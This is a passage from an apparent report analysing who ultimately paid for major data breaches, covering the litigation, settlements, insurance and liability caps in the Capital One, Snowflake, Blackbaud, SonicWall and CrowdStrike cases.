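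The fund also covered the victims' lawyers' fees and expenses, notices to class members, and administration. The lawyers asked for $63.3 million, a third of the fund, and the court awarded $53.2 million, or 28 percent. If notices and administration used the initial $15 million and the lawyers received the $2.3 million they had claimed in expenses, about $120 million was left for the victims. They could claim up to $25,000 each for documented losses and at least $25 an hour for a limited amount of lost time, and could sign up for identity protection.

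The fund works out to $1.94 per person affected. Paul Higgitt, a class member, objected that this was "absurdly low". Trenga overruled him, reasoning that a settlement is a compromise and that the plaintiffs might have lost on any of several undecided questions. Hundreds of thousands of people filed claims, a tiny fraction of the 98 million affected, and the lawyers expected those with valid out-of-pocket losses to recover all or nearly all of them. The figure per person is low mostly because so few people could show a loss.

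### The Canadian suits

The US settlement covered only US residents, so Canadians had to sue separately. Their cases have gone differently from province to province.

In Ontario, Rina Del Giudice and Daniel Wood sued both Capital One and Amazon. A judge dismissed the claim in August 2021 as "doomed to fail", as Canadian Lawyer's *Del Giudice v. Thompson* reports. He found that it broke the rules on how to plead a case and also failed in law. A Quebec judge who later read the decision thought the procedural problems were decisive, which makes the dismissal a weaker victory for Amazon than it first appears. The plaintiffs in a second Ontario case agreed to drop it, according to their law firm, Landy Marr Kats.

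In British Columbia, Duncan Campbell sued only Capital One, and in June 2022 the court allowed the case to go ahead as a class action. In July 2026 Charney Lawyers' *Capital One 2019 Data Breach Class Action* (2026) announced that the bank would pay C$35 million, roughly US$25 million, to settle claims from all of Canada except Quebec. The settlement needed the court's approval, and the hearing was set for 22 September. Class members could claim up to C$200 or C$275 for their time, depending on which data the theft may have exposed. They could also claim the cost of precautions such as credit monitoring, and up to C$50 in card fees. The announcement does not mention Amazon.

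The exception is Quebec, where Justice Bernard Tremblay of the Superior Court authorised Michael Royer to bring a class action against Capital One and Amazon in *Royer c. Capital One Bank (Canada Branch)* (2023). Amazon had argued that it had no legal relationship with the class because it had dealt only with Capital One. Royer produced an extract from AWS's Canadian website describing services for keeping consumers' personal information safe.

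At the authorisation stage, a Quebec court only screens out hopeless cases, and it generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Tremblay sent issues to trial concerning breach of contract, interference with privacy under Quebec's charter of rights, and punitive damages, but these apply only to Capital One. The issues for Amazon are whether it broke Quebec's private-sector privacy statute or the federal one, and whether it owes the class money.

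At first the only compensation at issue was the cost of monitoring card accounts beyond the two years the bank had offered for free. In February 2025 the Quebec Court of Appeal widened this to compensation in general, which can cover distress, and rejected both companies' attempts to end the case. They asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear them, and it refused on 19 March 2026, according to its docket in *Michael Royer, et al. v. Capital One Bank (Canada Branch)*.

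Seven years after the theft, Amazon still faces a claim from people who never had a contract with it. The amount is probably small. If Capital One's Canadian customers are distributed in proportion to population, a bit over a fifth of them are in Quebec, and a settlement at the same rate per person as in the rest of Canada would cost about C$10 million. A trial could produce a much larger award or none at all.

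Royer asks the court to hold the companies liable "solidarily", which would let the class collect the entire award from either one. Amazon could then seek reimbursement from Capital One for the bank's share, or perhaps for the whole award if their contract contains an indemnity. A judgment against Amazon would therefore not settle who finally paid.

### What Thompson owes

A US jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and computer crimes in 2022. Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced her to time served and five years' probation. In 2025 two of three appeal judges found that sentence "substantially unreasonable" and sent the case back, CyberScoop reported. Lasnik again imposed time served, with five years of supervised release, three of them in home confinement, and 250 hours of community service. He kept the original $40.7 million restitution order, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original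 sentence for Capital One hacker*.

Restitution would shift part of the loss to the person who caused it, but an individual can hardly pay that much. At $1,000 a month, Thompson would need about 3,400 years to pay it all. The order offsets the loss only by the amount she actually pays, which is probably close to nothing.

### The bank's net cost and the loss ledger

When Capital One announced the breach, it warned that the incident might cost $100 million to $150 million in 2019. It recorded $72 million in response costs that year, including customer notifications, credit monitoring, technology and legal help. It also recorded $34 million in insurance recoveries, reducing the net cost to $38 million.

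When the bank announced the breach, it said its cyber insurance had a $400 million limit and a $10 million deductible, with standard exclusions. The announcement does not show what insurers eventually paid. By the time of the US settlement, the bank was "fully reserved" for the $190 million, according to American Banker, meaning it had already charged the expense to its accounts. That does not show how much it expected to recover from insurers.

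| Cost | Amount | Who first bore it | Who bore it in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the breach in 2019 | $72 million | Capital One | Capital One, $38 million; its insurers, $34 million |
| OCC penalty | $80 million | Capital One | Capital One, as far as is known |
| US class settlement, including lawyers' fees | $190 million | Capital One, and victims for the expenses it refunded | Capital One and possibly its insurers; no known payment by Amazon |
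| Canadian settlement outside Quebec | About $25 million, if approved | Capital One, and victims for the expenses it refunds | Capital One and possibly its insurers |
| Quebec class action | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Victims' unclaimed time, expense and worry | No figure | Victims | Victims |
| Amazon's legal defence and new metadata service | Not published | Amazon | Amazon, unless Capital One reimbursed its legal costs |

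The first four rows add up to $367 million. The settlement already includes the lawyers' $53.2 million, so adding it would count it twice. The total leaves out the bank's response costs after 2019 and whatever it spent on better security.

The bank's own share is hard to determine because it depends on how much its insurers paid. Policies often exclude penalties like the OCC's, and the law may not allow insurers to cover them. The other costs came to $287 million, well within the policy limit. If insurers paid all of that except the $10 million deductible, they paid $277 million and Capital One paid $90 million, including the penalty. If they paid only the $34 million recorded for 2019, Capital One paid $333 million.

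The 2019 figures suggest an amount in between. Insurers covered about 55 percent of that year's costs above the deductible. If they covered all the insurable costs at the same rate, Capital One would have borne about $215 million. This is a rough estimate, because insurers may cover a larger or smaller share of a court settlement than of the cost of printing letters. Even the highest figure is about 6 percent of the $5.5 billion the bank earned in 2019.

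Amazon's costs are even harder to estimate, but they were probably much smaller. It paid lawyers through more than two years of litigation in the US, commissioned two expert reports, and has been defending itself in Canada since. It also built the new metadata service, which it might have done anyway. Amazon kept Capital One as a customer, and the bank went on promoting its use of the public cloud, according to Moore & Van Allen, although most other banks were more cautious about moving important systems there. If the breach made those banks slower to sign up, Amazon lost some business, but nobody has put a figure on it.

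## Snowflake's customers, 2024

Between April and June 2024, thieves copied data that about 165 organisations kept on Snowflake's cloud platform. According to the lawsuits that followed, the data concerned more than 500 million people. Three of Snowflake's customers, the phone company AT&T, the car-parts retailer Advance Auto Parts and the luxury retailer Neiman Marcus, have since agreed to pay a total of $41.5 million. In return, the people suing them also gave up their claims against Snowflake. No public document shows that Snowflake paid any of the money, but it still faces claims from many of the other people affected.

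### How the thieves got in

The thieves logged in with real passwords. Malware had collected them from computers outside Snowflake's systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Millions Impacted by Breach at Advance Auto Parts Linked to Snowflake Incident*. This kind of malware copies the passwords saved on any machine it infects, which could be an employee's laptop.

The thieves needed only a password for the accounts they entered. OODA Loop's *Millions Impacted by Breach at Advance Auto Parts Linked to Snowflake Incident* reports that these accounts had no multi-factor authentication and no network allow list, which limits logins to approved network addresses. Either safeguard would probably have stopped most of the thefts. After stealing the data, the thieves threatened to leak it unless the victims paid.

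The stolen data varied widely by company. AT&T lost records of calls and texts from about six months of 2022, covering nearly all its mobile customers. The records showed who had contacted whom and how often, but did not include Social Security numbers. Advance Auto Parts lost data on employees and job applicants that did include Social Security numbers, along with less sensitive data on its shoppers. *26-летнему хакеру грозит до 32 лет тюрьмы за один из крупнейших взломов* (Antipov, 2026) reported in August that the Ticketmaster theft affected about 560 million users worldwide and that a 26-year-old hacker faced up to 32 years in prison. As with Paige Thompson, an individual could repay only a small fraction of such losses.

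### Why claimants blame Snowflake

The thefts look like customer-side compromises, and one lawsuit made this case against Neiman Marcus. *Neiman Marcus Facing Class Action Lawsuit Over 2024 Data Breach*, on ClassAction.org, quotes the complaint as alleging that Snowflake offered multi-factor authentication and the retailer declined it.

The same fact can support a claim against Snowflake. If Snowflake already had the safeguard, it could have made it compulsory, which would have made stolen passwords useless in most cases. Password theft is common enough that a company holding data for hundreds of large businesses should expect it. Snowflake was also the only party that could have protected every customer's account, and it could have done so with one policy change.

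Snowflake responds that its customers were businesses able to make their own security decisions. Some companies have good reasons to want control over how their staff and software log in, and a compulsory second factor can break automated connections. This is a reasonable defence against a customer that declined the safeguard, but a weaker one against an AT&T subscriber or a job applicant at Advance Auto Parts, who had no say in the decision and probably didn't know that Snowflake held their data.

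A jury could find both Snowflake and its customers at fault. Every lawsuit in the combined case accuses both of failing to protect the data and failing to give timely notice of the theft, according to the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*.

### What the customers agreed to pay

AT&T's settlement is worth $177 million, but only $28 million of it concerns Snowflake. The other $149 million is for a separate set of AT&T data that appeared on the dark web in March 2024. Counting the whole settlement as a cost of the Snowflake thefts would overstate AT&T's payment more than sixfold.

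Judge Sidney Fitzwater approved the settlement on 2 October 2026, according to Daily Voice's *AT&T's $177M Data Breach Settlement Approved* (2026). AT&T has denied wrongdoing. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2025), filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, does not require AT&T to pay most of the money until the time for appeals has run out. If nobody appealed, that payment was due in late November. Dozens of people had objected to the settlement, so an appeal was possible.

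The fund works out to about 26 cents for each of the 109 million accounts reported in *AT&T’s $177M Data Breach Settlement Wins US Court Approval* (Insurance Journal, 2025). Customers can claim up to $2,500 for documented losses, and most others who filed a claim should get between $6.50 and $7.10. The judge awarded the lawyers $59 million, a third of the two funds combined. If they took a third of each, about $18.7 million remains for the Snowflake claims and administration. That would cover fewer than 3 million payments of $6.50, so the vast majority of account holders will get nothing.

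The type of data probably explains much of why the figure is low. AT&T's other breach affected about 73 million account holders and exposed Social Security numbers. The fund for that breach comes to roughly $2 per person, and people whose Social Security numbers were exposed should receive about $40 each.

Advance Auto Parts settled for $10 million and Neiman Marcus for $3.5 million. Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025) confirms both sums and reports that Judge Brian Morris, who oversees the combined case in Montana, gave both settlements final approval on 23 October 2025.

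The Advance Auto Parts fund covers about 2.3 million people and amounts to $4.35 per person. Each person could claim up to $5,000 for documented losses, and either two years of credit monitoring or a cash payment estimated at $100. Californians could claim roughly another $100 under their state's privacy law. Both $100 estimates were based on few people filing claims.

Nobody has established how many people the Neiman Marcus theft affected. The retailer reported 64,472 people to the authorities in Maine, while the complaint cites analysts who found more than 31 million email addresses. The settlement is worth about $54 per person on the lower figure and 11 cents on the higher one. It pays for credit monitoring and up to $2,500 in documented losses, but people without documented losses get no flat cash payment.

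All three companies had agreed on the main terms by the end of March 2025, about seven months before Morris ruled on whether the claims against Snowflake and its other customers could proceed. The amounts therefore reflect the plaintiffs' risk that the court would dismiss all their claims early, and companies that settle later may have to pay more.

### How the releases protect Snowflake

Each of the three settlement agreements is between the plaintiffs and the Snowflake customer they sued. Snowflake signed none of them, but all three list it among the "Released Parties" and let it enforce the release as if it had signed. Amazon had the same arrangement in Capital One's US settlement.

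In the Advance Auto Parts case, the *Settlement Agreement* provided that the release would take effect automatically about a month after final approval, unless someone appealed. Class members who had not opted out could then no longer pursue the claims it covered, even if they had never applied for money. Snowflake and the six named plaintiffs then jointly asked Morris for an order dismissing the claims against Snowflake.

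Morris did so in the US District Court for the District of Montana on 19 December 2025. He dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can never bring them again, and barred all class members from starting new cases over anything they had released. The same day, he dismissed the Neiman Marcus claimants' case against Snowflake, also with prejudice. He did not decide in either order whether Snowflake had been careless.

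The customers had their own reasons to include Snowflake. Advance Auto Parts states in its agreement that it was settling partly to resolve allegations against Snowflake that were based on the allegations against Advance Auto Parts. The release also protected Advance Auto Parts from a risk that Capital One had faced. If Snowflake had lost a later case, it could have used the uncapped indemnity in its standard terms to make Advance Auto Parts cover its costs. Advance Auto Parts could cancel the deal if more than 1 percent of the class, about 23,000 people, opted out and kept their right to sue.

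The Advance Auto Parts release only partly protects Snowflake, because it excludes claims over shoppers' profiles, orders, loyalty accounts and purchase histories. *Advance Auto Parts Data Breach*, a page on the breach-checking site Have I Been Pwned, puts the number of email addresses in the stolen data at 79 million, compared with 2.3 million people in the settlement. Shoppers can still sue Snowflake, but someone who lost only an email address and a purchase record would struggle to prove much harm.

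AT&T's deal releases Snowflake too, and it covers far more people. According to the settlement's official website, *In Re: AT&T Inc. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, customers who did nothing would lose the right to sue any of the released parties. Once that release takes effect, Snowflake will face little remaining legal risk from AT&T's customers. The expected next step is another dismissal order in Montana.

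### Whether Snowflake contributed

Each of the three agreements makes the customer responsible for funding the settlement, and none requires Snowflake to pay. Under the AT&T agreement, AT&T's payment discharges any financial obligation that the other released parties might have under the settlement.

Not all of the settlements require the money to come from the customer's account. AT&T agreed to "pay or cause to be paid" its $28 million, and Advance Auto Parts and Neiman Marcus could also have someone else make their deposits. Lawyers commonly use such wording so that an insurer can pay directly. It would also allow Snowflake to pay under a separate private agreement.

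Snowflake's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its annual filing for the year to January 2026, reports no material losses in any of the last three financial years from the company's promises to protect customers and others against third-party claims. This is partial evidence that Snowflake did not reimburse Advance Auto Parts or Neiman Marcus on a large scale, because the deadlines for funding their settlements fell within that period and a large reimbursement should have appeared.

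A small contribution from Snowflake might not have appeared in its accounts. Its product revenue that year was $4.47 billion, and even the full $10 million from Advance Auto Parts would be about 0.2 percent of that, which accountants could easily treat as immaterial. Snowflake could also have given a customer a discount, which would not count as an indemnity loss, and most of AT&T's payment was not due until after the financial year had ended. Snowflake still most likely contributed nothing, because its customers had their own reasons to pay for its release and nobody has produced evidence that Snowflake paid.

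| Cost | Amount | Who first bore it | Who bore it in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T settlement for this breach | $28 million | AT&T, once the payment is due | AT&T and possibly its insurers; no known payment by Snowflake |
| Advance Auto Parts settlement | $10 million | Advance Auto Parts | The company and possibly its insurers; no known payment by Snowflake |
| Neiman Marcus settlement | $3.5 million | Neiman Marcus | The company and possibly its insurers; no known payment by Snowflake |
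| Customers' investigations, notices and any ransoms | Not published | Customers | Customers and their insurers, unless Snowflake reimbursed them |
| Snowflake's legal defence | Not published | Snowflake | Snowflake and possibly its insurers |
| Claims still in court | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Data subjects' unclaimed losses and time | No figure | Data subjects | Data subjects |

### The claims that remain

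Snowflake has not been able to end the litigation. On 28 October 2025, Judge Morris refused to dismiss the consumer suits against Snowflake and several of its customers. MLex's *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward* (2025) reports that claims under consumer laws in California, Montana and Massachusetts could go ahead. The next day he largely rejected attempts to dismiss claims brought by financial institutions and, separately, by parents and students in the Los Angeles school district, Bloomberg Law reported.

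The California claim could be expensive because the state's privacy law lets residents whose data was stolen seek a fixed sum, originally $100 to $750 each, without proving that they lost money. A million successful claimants would be entitled to at least $100 million, more than twice the three settlements combined. Snowflake can still argue that the law does not apply to a company that only stores data for others.

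Snowflake filed its answers to the remaining complaints on 19 December 2025, the day Morris dismissed the settled claims. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence. Snowflake also faces a class action in British Columbia.

Ticketmaster matters most to what happens next because it had by far the most affected users and has announced no settlement. By July 2026 the judge had ordered it to hand over material about its investigation of the breach and its spending on security. Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL* reports that he also fined it $5,000 for abusing the discovery process. The material could help Snowflake if it shows that Ticketmaster ignored warnings or available safeguards, but could hurt Snowflake if Ticketmaster's investigators blamed the platform.

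At AT&T's rate of 26 cents per account, a settlement for 560 million Ticketmaster users would cost about $144 million. The real figure could be very different, since many of those users live outside the United States and the stolen data was different from AT&T's. If Ticketmaster follows the other customers, it will pay and obtain a release for Snowflake. But Ticketmaster now has more reason to demand a contribution from Snowflake, because both companies have failed to get the case dismissed.

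LendingTree, an online loan marketplace, and an insurance-comparison subsidiary have also failed to get their users' claims out of court and into private arbitration, which would usually prevent a class action. By early November 2026 a federal appeals court had ruled against them because the design of their websites meant users had never really agreed to the terms, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL*.

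### Snowflake's accounts and growth

Snowflake told investors in March 2026 that it could not estimate its possible loss, or a range of losses, from the breach litigation. It did estimate a range of zero to $25 million, plus interest, for a dispute with one former employee. The lack of an estimate for the breach cases therefore does not mean that Snowflake expects to pay nothing. Snowflake also said it did not believe any of its current legal proceedings would materially harm its finances.

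The same filing lists two shareholder class actions. One dates from February 2024, before the thefts began. The other dates from February 2026, and Snowflake does not connect it with the breach.

Customers did not leave in large numbers. Snowflake's product revenue grew 29 percent in the year to January 2026. In the final quarter of that year, the company gained a net 740 customers, its largest quarterly gain yet. The value of business that customers had contracted for but Snowflake had not yet recorded as revenue rose 42 percent to $9.77 billion.

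The retention figure is more informative because it follows existing customers. Snowflake takes the contract customers that used its platform in the first month of a two-year period and compares their spending in the second year with the first. For the January 2026 figure, that period began in February 2024, two months before the thefts, so the group very likely includes most of the organisations that lost data. Together, these customers spent 25 percent more in the second year, with any that left counted as spending nothing.

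Even this measure could miss some damage. Most of the first year came after the thefts had started, so if customers cut their spending immediately, the lower base would make later growth look better. As with Microsoft, demand for AI and the difficulty of switching could also explain some of the growth.

Snowflake could have lost a fair amount of business and still reported 29 percent growth. Each percentage point of growth that year equaled about $35 million in revenue. If the breach reduced growth by two points, Snowflake lost about $70 million in sales, more than the three customers agreed to pay in settlements.

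## When business customers and their insurers sue the provider

Capital One and three of Snowflake's customers settled with the people whose data the thieves took, and the settlements released their providers from those people's claims. A customer can also sue its provider for its own losses from the theft, as an AI developer might if thieves took its model weights from the provider. The lawyer Erin Illman said that most breach lawsuits used to come from consumers or regulators, but that businesses are increasingly suing their own security suppliers, according to Bradley's *Erin Illman Quoted in Dark Reading* (2026).

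### What the customer has to prove

A business customer usually sues for breach of contract, negligence or both. A contract claim can enforce only what the provider promised. A negligence claim requires a duty that exists apart from the contract, and US states disagree about whether a company that stores other people's data has one. Many courts also apply the economic loss rule, which stops one party to a contract from suing the other for negligence over purely financial losses.

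The customer must then show that the provider fell short of its duty. The theft alone does not prove this, because a skilled thief can get past reasonable security. To prove causation, the customer must show that the provider's failure let the thief in and that the theft made the customer spend or lose money. The customer must also prove the amount, which is easy for a lawyer's invoice but hard for a lost business opportunity. Any damages the customer proves are still subject to the contract's cap and exclusions.

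The main rulings against Blackbaud and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike were on motions to dismiss, so they don't establish that either company was at fault. At that stage, the judge assumes that the customer's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Courts consider the evidence later.

### Blackbaud's breach and its contract

The best-documented of these disputes followed the 2020 attack on Blackbaud, which hosts donor records for charities and schools. Judge Kathleen Miller of the Delaware Superior Court set out the allegations in a 2025 opinion. The attacker entered on 7 February with one customer's password, then moved between many customers' systems by exploiting weaknesses that Blackbaud had not fixed. By the time Blackbaud noticed in May, the attacker had copied more than a million files concerning over 13,000 customers, about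 a quarter of Blackbaud's customers. Blackbaud paid a ransom to have the copies deleted.

The stolen password belonged to a customer, but the spread to 13,000 others was Blackbaud's failure. According to the customers' insurers, Blackbaud kept unencrypted data on obsolete servers that it no longer patched, and held some of it years longer than it needed to. A security analyst had warned the company about remote access to its machines. Employees knew the risk was high and sometimes switched machines off because of it.

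On 16 July, Blackbaud told customers about the attack. It had checked the names of the stolen files but not their contents, yet it assured customers that the attacker had not accessed bank details or Social Security numbers and that they did not need to do anything. It included a "Toolkit" with the notice, which advised customers to ask their lawyers whether they had to notify donors and supplied sample letters. A few days later, Blackbaud learned that the attacker had accessed bank details or Social Security numbers for some customers, but it did not disclose this publicly until 29 September.

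Blackbaud had promised these customers "commercially reasonable" security, notice of any breach within 72 hours, and reasonable efforts to mitigate the harm. The contract limited each customer's recovery to $25,000 or six months' fees, whichever was greater, and the limit applied to negligence claims as well as contract claims. It also excluded indirect and consequential losses.

### Why the insurers lost twice and then won

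Travelers, Philadelphia Indemnity and several related insurers had covered about a hundred of these customers. The insurers reimbursed them for the cost of responding to the breach, then sued Blackbaud by subrogation. The first complaints sought more than $2.1 million.

Miller dismissed those complaints in March 2024. The insurers had attached none of the contracts and admitted that they had not found them all. They alleged that Blackbaud's security was substandard but did not say what standard it should have met. Miller cited an estimate that 83 percent of organisations had suffered more than one data breach in 2022, and reasoned that a data breach alone could not show that Blackbaud had broken its contracts.

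The negligence claims failed because the insurers did not establish that Blackbaud owed a duty of care. Blackbaud told the court that it had found no Delaware case recognising a general duty to protect confidential information, and the insurers could not name one from Delaware or New York. They cited Massachusetts and South Carolina law, which Miller declined to apply. Their claim of gross negligence, which means an extreme departure from ordinary care, rested mainly on how much data Blackbaud held and how likely an attack was, and Miller found this insufficient.

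The insurers filed new complaints that included a sample contract and the details about old servers and ignored warnings. Miller dismissed the case again in April 2025, this time permanently. The new complaints treated the customers as a group and did not specify what data each customer had stored, which privacy laws applied, or what each customer had spent the money on. Miller thought Blackbaud could not defend itself against any individual claim without those facts.

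Miller also found a gap in the insurers' argument on causation. They read Blackbaud's promise to mitigate the harm from a breach as an obligation to investigate for every customer and send any legally required notices. But the promise covered all breaches, including ones that reasonable security would not have stopped. On the insurers' reading, Blackbaud would have owed all that work even when it had done nothing wrong, although the contract limited its liability for its own wrongdoing.

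The insurers also argued that customers had to investigate for themselves because they could not trust what Blackbaud told them. But the customers seemed to have begun their investigations after the July notice, before anyone knew it was wrong, so the error could hardly have prompted the spending.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Miller's decision on 13 February 2026. Chief Justice Seitz wrote that the customers had identical contracts, complained of the same failures and had the same kinds of expenses, and that Blackbaud knew better than they did what the attacker had accessed. Details specific to one customer could wait for discovery. Miller had drawn on cases in which health insurers sued tobacco companies on behalf of patients they had not named. Seitz thought the comparison was poor because each of those patients had a different injury.

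Seitz also took a broader view of causation. The insurers alleged that Blackbaud broke several security promises, not just the mitigation promise, and then left its customers to deal with the consequences. New York law, which governs the contracts, requires the breach to be a "substantial factor" in producing the damage, and whether it was one is normally a question for trial.

Haynes Boone's *Halprin in Law360* (2026) points out that the insurers won at the pleading stage. The ruling covers only their contract claims, because they did not appeal the dismissal of their negligence claims. The case went back to the Superior Court, and no later decision seems to be public.

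### How much the contract could still take away

The cap may matter less in this case than it seems. Travelers wants back the $1.56 million it paid to 78 customers, plus $550,000 in deductibles that some of them paid. The total averages about $27,000 per customer, slightly above the $25,000 that every customer could recover under the cap. Customers with unusually large costs would lose more, unless they had also paid the provider high fees.

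The exclusion of consequential losses could defeat the whole claim. Direct losses follow naturally from the broken promise, while consequential losses depend on the customer's particular circumstances. The insurers say the expenses were direct, which is plausible because a company that stores donors' personal details should expect a theft to lead to legal work and notification letters. Blackbaud says they were consequential, and it can point out that the cost varied with each customer's data and local laws. Miller never had to decide the question, and Seitz left it for later in the case.

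The insurers also argue that New York law makes the exclusion unenforceable. New York courts generally refuse to enforce such limits in cases of gross negligence, but they define it narrowly, as conduct close to intentional wrongdoing. The analyst's warnings and the unpatched servers would help the insurers show gross negligence, and are much stronger evidence of it than the amount of data Blackbaud held.

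Travelers and Blackbaud also dispute the deductibles. Customers assigned Travelers their right to recover them, but Blackbaud argues that the contract forbade assignment without its consent. If Blackbaud is right, Travelers loses about a quarter of its claim regardless of the facts of the breach.

Providers can also change their future contracts. One lawyer told Law360 that suppliers may respond to Seitz's ruling by limiting their liability further or restricting subrogation. Another expected insurers to look more closely at these clauses before selling a policy. A customer that signed away its insurer's right to sue might pay more for insurance, and so bear part of the provider's risk before any theft.

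### Trinity Health's better contract

Trinity Health, a hospital group that used Blackbaud for patient and donor records, had negotiated more specific promises. Within ten days of a breach, Blackbaud had to give Trinity a report identifying each patient whose health information the attacker had accessed. Blackbaud also had to cooperate in limiting the harm.

According to Trinity, Blackbaud sent a report that lacked the identifying details and then declined to help further. Trinity worked out for itself that the breach had exposed the records of about 3.2 million patients, and it concluded that federal health privacy law required it to notify them. Trinity and its insurer, Aspen American, sued Blackbaud in federal court in Indiana.

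The court dismissed their suit in August 2022. It was not persuaded that the attack had caused expenses for which the law allows compensation, according to Orrick's *District Court dismisses ransomware suit alleging negligence* (2022). Their amended complaint tied each type of expense to a particular promise or regulation, and in May 2023 Judge Jon DeGuilio let the contract claims proceed. He found most of the damages compensable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Contract Claims Advance Against Blackbaud Over Data Breach* (2023).

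DeGuilio dismissed the negligence and gross negligence claims. The HIPAA Journal's *Blackbaud Had No Common Law Duty* explains that Indiana law imposes no general duty on suppliers to keep data confidential when customers entrust it to them. Business customers have failed in negligence claims against Blackbaud in two states, while negligence claims against Accellion and Snowflake by people who had no contract with them have survived the same stage. State law explains some of the difference. Courts may also have less sympathy for a hospital group that could bargain for protection than for a patient who could not.

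Trinity's contract also made causation easier to prove. If a provider promises to list the affected patients and doesn't, the cost of compiling the list results directly from the broken promise. The customers in the Delaware case had only a general promise of reasonable efforts. Trinity's contract claims got past a motion to dismiss less than three years after Blackbaud announced the breach, while the Delaware claims took more than five and a half years and required an appeal.

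The outcome of Trinity's case is not public. By the end of 2024, Blackbaud faced only two active suits from insurers, which match the two in Delaware, so Trinity's had evidently ended. It most likely ended in a private settlement, since the contract claims had survived.

### What the breach cost Blackbaud

| Cost to the end of 2025 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Settlement with 49 states and the District of Columbia | 49.5 |
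| Settlement with California | 6.8 |
| Settlement with the SEC | 3.0 |
| Lawyers, consultants, customers' claims and everything else | 118.9 |
| **Total recorded expense** | **178.2** |
| Paid by Blackbaud's insurers | 50.0 |
| **Left with Blackbaud's shareholders** | **128.2** |

The Indiana Attorney General, who jointly led the states' investigation, confirms the $49.5 million. The California figure is rounded and comes from the company's accounts on CapEdge. The totals come from Blackbaud's *2025 Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors, and exclude spending on better security. The "everything else" row is the total minus the three regulators' settlements. Blackbaud's costs passed its insurance limit in early 2022, before any of the regulators settled, so its shareholders bore all later costs.

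The people whose data was compromised received very little. In May 2024 a federal court in South Carolina refused to let them sue as a class because their lawyers had not shown a workable way to identify its members. Blackbaud settled the case in the third quarter of 2025 for what it calls an "insignificant" sum. It paid $1.8 million that quarter on all the breach claims for which it had set money aside, so the settlement was probably no larger. Canadian claimants also settled for an insignificant amount, which went to charities.

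By the end of 2025, the two Delaware suits were the only unresolved claims from customers. Together they sought about $2.7 million, which was 1.5 percent of what the breach had already cost the company and less than a twentieth of what it had paid regulators.

### Marquis v. SonicWall

Thieves sometimes use what they steal from a provider to break into its customers' systems. Marquis Software Solutions, a Texas company that handles data for banks and credit unions, says this happened to it. In August 2025 hackers got through its firewall, stole personal and financial data and deployed ransomware. The attack affected 74 US banks, according to CyberMaterial.

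SonicWall made the firewall and ran a cloud service that stored backups of its customers' firewall settings. In mid-September 2025, about a month after the attack on Marquis, it disclosed that hackers had taken backups from that service. *Marquis sues firewall provider SonicWall* reports that SonicWall at first said the breach affected fewer than 5 percent of its customers. In October it conceded that the hackers had taken every customer's backup files.

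SonicWall kept the backups on Amazon's cloud, so it was both Marquis's provider and Amazon's customer. The hackers got in by brute force (making many guesses until one works), according to TechRadar's *Marquis confirms data breach, point finger of blame at SonicWall firewall*. The theft was a provider-side compromise from Marquis's position, but Amazon could call it customer-side because SonicWall maintained the servers.

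Marquis sued SonicWall in Texas in February 2026, alleging gross negligence and misrepresentation. According to SC Media's *Marquis takes legal action against SonicWall over ransomware intrusion*, Marquis says that SonicWall created the vulnerability with a code change in February 2025 and that the stolen files contained details of Marquis's firewall settings and emergency passcodes. An emergency passcode lets anyone who has it bypass multi-factor authentication.

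Causation is likely to decide the case. SonicWall denies a direct connection between the two breaches, and it has not disclosed when the hackers first reached its backups. If that was after 14 August 2025, when the hackers entered Marquis's network, the claim fails. Investigators also suspected at first that the hackers had used an unpatched flaw, which would suggest that Marquis's own maintenance was at fault. Later findings shifted suspicion to the backups, but SonicWall will probably still argue the earlier theory.

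The dates also help Marquis answer an argument providers often make, that the customer should have replaced its passwords after the breach, because SonicWall gave no warning until a month after Marquis was attacked. Marquis can less easily blame its losses on SonicWall's understatement of the breach, since that also came after the attack.

Marquis is seeking more than its own repair costs from SonicWall. It faces more than 36 consumer class actions and has asked for indemnification and contribution, according to *Marquis Ransomware Attack Spurs Litigation Against SonicWall, Class Actions* in Today's General Counsel. Contribution is a right to make another wrongdoer pay part of what the claimant owes to a third party. If Marquis wins contribution, SonicWall will bear part of the data subjects' losses even if none of them sues SonicWall. Capital One and the customers of Snowflake released or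 protected their providers when they settled with consumers, whereas Marquis is trying to make its provider pay.

No ruling on Marquis's claims seems to be public. Marquis alleges gross negligence, which suggests that it expects SonicWall to rely on a liability cap.

### Can gross negligence defeat a cap?

Delta Air Lines' suit against CrowdStrike tests this question, though it concerns an outage rather than a theft. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed their computers, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta estimates that the outage led to $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses but saved it $50 million on fuel, according to 2LT International News. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, wrote that the company's liability should be under $10 million (Associated Press, *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame*,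 2024). If he is right, Delta can recover less than 2 percent of its estimated $500 million net loss.

Many US states will not enforce a liability cap if the provider was grossly negligent, so customers have a strong incentive to allege gross negligence and providers have an equally strong one to get the allegation dismissed early. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of a Georgia state court let Delta's gross negligence claim against CrowdStrike proceed. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes two of the reasons. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer, and CrowdStrike's president had said publicly that the company had done something "horribly wrong".

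Ellerbe's ruling gave Delta a chance to prove gross negligence but did not remove the cap. Carlinsky said afterwards that he expected Georgia law to limit any damages to a few million dollars. The standard Delta had to meet was also low, because a Georgia judge can dismiss a claim only if it is certain to fail, as Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* explains.

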